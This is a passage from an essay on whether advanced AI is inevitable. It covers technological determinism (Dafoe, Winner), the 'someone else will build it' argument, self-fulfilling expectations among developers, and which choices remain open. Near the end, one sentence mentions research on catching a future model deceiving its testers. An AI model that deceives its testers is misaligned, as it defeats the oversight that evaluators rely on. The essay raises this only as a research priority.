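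AI probably gives its users a large enough advantage, and competition between companies spreads it much faster than Perry's ships could. But the theory gives little reason to doubt that a dozen developers could wait ten years, which would be a very long time for safety research. The pressure also has to come from somebody outside the agreement, and if every capable country had joined, none would be left to apply it as Perry did. Dafoe's mechanism therefore supports the forecast about AI only as long as nothing binds all the actors, which is one of the argument's premises.

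Competition can also favor something that ruins everyone. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed environmental limits above military and economic ones, because a society can defeat its neighbors and still be unable to live off its land. Advanced AI might pose a similar problem for the whole world, since whoever built it fastest would keep winning until the disaster.

Dafoe thinks breakthroughs in AI can come only within a fairly narrow period. Researchers knew the basic method for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. Once computers are that cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody soon finds whatever is missing. This argument fits the record of simultaneous discovery, but it assumes a supply of cheap computing, which a few companies and governments have a lot of control over.

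### Winner and technological drift

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner suggested calling technological change "technological drift" instead of determinism, because many separate innovations were heading toward very uncertain destinations. People make choices along the way, and a few people's choices bind many others, but the small adaptations add up to results that nobody chose. Dafoe counts Winner among the scholars who wrote as if technology had a will of its own, but Winner's position was milder than that.

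He illustrates this with the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who replaced their skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles in the 1960s. The snowmobiles gave them the faster herding they wanted, but they no longer spent the winter close to their animals, so the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines and had to give up herding, and a very equal society soon had rich and poor.

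In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) wrote that technological determinism was "much too strong" and did little justice to the real choices people face. He called the problem "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, in which people keep entering into social contracts and learn the terms only after signing. By the time those who lose from a technology have organized, it is usually too late to do more than ask for compensation.

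Winner and Dafoe disagree about what would happen if people began choosing their technologies deliberately. Dafoe expects a society that refuses a powerful technology to be overtaken by one that accepts it. Winner thinks societies have hardly tried to make such decisions, so their failure to control technology is partly political. The Skolts' adoption of snowmobiles partly supports Winner, because no rival herders were forcing the machines on them. But once some families had snowmobiles, the others had trouble competing.

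Sleepwalking describes AI companies' customers better than the people who run the companies, who publish long warnings about what they are doing. A firm that buys a coding assistant wants working code and probably gives no thought to superintelligence, but its money helps pay for the next model. The Americans who voted for limits on data centers in November 2026 are a partial exception to Winner's rule, because they organized before most of the effects had arrived.

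### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

An AI developer who accepts that the outcome is a default may conclude that taking part does no harm. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If I don't build it, someone else will.
2. Theirs will arrive just as soon and be at least as dangerous.
3. Building it is wrong only if it leaves the world worse off than it would otherwise have been.

Therefore, it is not wrong for me to build it.

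Politicians use the same argument to defend selling weapons to oppressive governments. According to Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Prince Charles allegedly used it too after visiting an arms fair in Dubai. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls it the "inconsequence argument" and replies that these sales often do leave the victims worse off.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most careful defense of this reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines Sophie, a doctor who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If she turned the job down, a slightly less able doctor would take it and save nine, so her taking the job saves only one additional life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. If Sophie worked for an oil company and donated much of her salary, and her replacement would have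 caused the same pollution and donated nothing, the world would be better off with her in the job.

This argument works because the number of jobs is fixed, so Sophie takes a place that someone else would have filled. The founder of an AI company instead adds a competitor to the existing ones. The first premise may still be true for the founder, since others will build AI anyway, but the second is doubtful, because an extra competitor can make everyone hurry. The argument applies much better to an ordinary engineer at an AI company, but less well to a star researcher, whom AI companies compete to hire because such people are hard to replace.

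#### When leaving changes nothing

Suppose an engineer quits and an equally good one takes the job. The first two premises are then true, so the argument depends on the third. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) summarizes a well-known reason to doubt it, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover gave in 1975. A hundred bandits find a hundred villagers who each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit has done as much harm as if he had stolen one whole lunch.

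Glover's principle gives an engineer a share of the responsibility for what a thousand colleagues do together. It is less help when one person's withdrawal really would leave the total unchanged. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives the example of two factories that each dump enough poison in a river to kill all the fish. Neither could have saved the fish by not dumping, so neither is responsible under the common rule that people are to blame only for what they could have prevented. The paper calls this a responsibility gap. But either factory could have prevented the gap by not dumping, because the other would then have been responsible for killing the fish.

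An AI company that held back would deprive its rivals of an excuse for going ahead, though they might do so anyway. Bernard Williams thought that people could also have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with the outcome. In his example, George opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. His integrity gives him a strong reason to decline, even though somebody else will take the job. MacAskill agrees about George but points out that many people have no such commitment against the job they are considering.

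#### When leaving delays the result

If all three frontier companies stopped, Chinese developers would still need some months to catch up, so someone else would build advanced AI, but not as soon. If advanced AI were going to kill everyone, bringing it forward by six months would take half a year of life from each of 8 billion people. That is 4 billion years in total, or the equivalent of 50 million 80-year lives. If it were going to cure most diseases instead, having it six months earlier would save many lives. Either way, the companies would be responsible for the difference, even if the technology was coming eventually.

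Replaceability also reduces the credit for good work. Researchers worried about AI safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe suggests that without them companies might have developed it about two years later, because badly behaved models don't sell. A developer that discounts the harm it does because rivals would have done the same should also discount the benefit of its safety research.

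#### When leaving changes who leads

In Williams's example, George also learns that whoever took the job in his place would make chemical weapons with far more enthusiasm. A careful AI company makes a similar claim about its rivals. If the company is right, the world is better off with it in the lead. But then it is claiming to make a large difference, so it can't also say that its decision to build AI doesn't matter.

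MacAskill gives Oskar Schindler as an example of someone who justified such a position. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. The defense is convincing because he did so much that a replacement would not have done. By that standard, Anthropic can point to its refusal to drop two limits on military use, which lost it government work. It would also have to count against itself any extra speed that its success has forced on others.

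### When believing it helps to make it true

Many critics object that calling AI unstoppable helps make it so. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen wrote that even if technology does not drive history, powerful people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with their remark.

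*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for consequences of the belief that AI is inevitable in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI. At the first hearing, Sam Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people could get used to it, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He did not include the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study concludes that belief in inevitability makes legislators' jobs easier, because they don't have to solve a problem they believe can't be prevented.

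That is unfair to Blumenthal, who a few months later joined Senator Josh Hawley in proposing that developers of advanced AI should need a license from an independent regulator. He rightly doubted that a pause would happen, but he still tried to shape what would happen instead. The study does show how early people with the power to restrict AI dropped the option of not building it from their discussion.

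The best reply to the critics is that a belief can be self-fulfilling and still be correct. Suppose there are ten developers, and each will pause only if it expects at least six of the others to pause. Everyone will pause if they all expect that, and nobody will if they all expect nobody to, so either shared belief would turn out to be correct. But if they all expect nobody to pause, one developer can't change the result by becoming more hopeful, because the other nine would carry on and its new expectation would be wrong.

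So an executive may be right that her rivals will keep building advanced AI, even though her belief is part of the reason they do. To stop, the developers have to change their expectations together and in public, so inspections and conditional promises matter more than optimism. Changing expectations would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer does better by continuing even if the others stop.

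Belief clearly has produced some of the competition. Altman proposed what became OpenAI because he was convinced that almost nothing could stop AI. Dafoe's theory shows why it is hard to tell how much of the rest belief explains. People rarely wait for competition to punish them. They imagine the contest and prepare for it, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. Dafoe concedes that an observer could attribute the same behavior to an ideology.

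Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will waste their effort where the pressure against them is strongest. He directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which stands to benefit if people believe AI is coming anyway. His advice is still sound, but it also applies to people who wrongly think something is impossible, because they miss opportunities.

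### The people who could decide otherwise

A more serious objection to the claim that nobody chooses the result is that only a few people are in charge. The heads of the three frontier companies can foresee the results of their actions and can talk to each other, and two of them have said they would prefer a pause if everyone joined. In this respect they are much more like the truck owners than like the 2,400 drivers.

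Together, however, the leading developers could delay progress at the frontier by only some months, until the developers behind them caught up, and they could not prevent advanced AI without help from governments. It is fair to hold them responsible for whether that delay happens, and for whatever they do to make a longer one easier or harder to arrange.

Companies in the chip supply chain have a different kind of power. If ASML stopped selling its chipmaking machines, for example, no other company could supply them for years. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. Officials therefore know that this bottleneck works, but they have used it to hold back only one competitor. Even if ASML stopped all its sales, the chips already in data centers would keep running, and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with them.

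The governments of the United States and China come closest to controlling the outcome, since nearly all the actors able to build advanced AI are in one country or the other. Neither can decide it alone, because each has reason to fear that the other would keep developing AI if it stopped. But each can develop methods of inspection, fund safety research and find out what its own companies are doing without the other's agreement. If a later agreement fails because they didn't do this work, the failure will be partly their choice.

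Advanced AI built by many competitors would still be a default, because it would not have resulted from a decision that bound all of them. But some people would have had more influence over the outcome than others. Most of the world's people can say, as Winner did about supertankers, that "we do not remember having been consulted," but a few hundred executives and officials did have a say.

### What people can choose if AI is coming anyway

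Even Vinge, who thought nothing could prevent superhuman intelligence, did not think people were helpless. "We are the initiators," he wrote, and compared the situation to an avalanche, which small things can set off. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

The pace of development is the hardest thing to choose, because developers would have to slow down together, which the companies discussed doing in 2026. If Dafoe is right that breakthroughs arrive soon after computing becomes cheap enough, limits on computing could delay them by years, while trying to suppress a particular idea would achieve little.

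The order in which technologies arrive may be easier to influence, since one donor or laboratory can bring a piece of work forward. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He warns that this is harder than it looks, because one has to find a useful technology that others aren't already pursuing and also predict its effects. Anyone who could reliably find such technologies could get rich. For AI, he suggests work that companies don't need for their current products, such as ways to catch a future model deceiving its testers.

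Vinge tried to choose an order himself, hoping that amplifying human intelligence, for example by teaming people with computers, would be safer than building separate machine minds. But after listing several projects, he concluded that some of them were also "a little scary", because people with amplified minds could become a sinister elite.

Technological momentum makes safeguards harder to add later. Companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on data centers by 2032. If inspectors will ever need chips that record how they were used, engineers should design them before most of those data centers are full. Replacing chips already installed would be far more expensive, and the owners would have good reason to resist.

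Distribution depends least on worldwide agreement. A country that can't stop AI can still tax the profits, pay people who lose their jobs and decide who may use the technology on whom, although companies may threaten to move elsewhere. The Skolt Sámi probably couldn't have kept snowmobiles out of Finland, but they might have bought them jointly and shared them, so that families who couldn't afford their own could still keep their reindeer.
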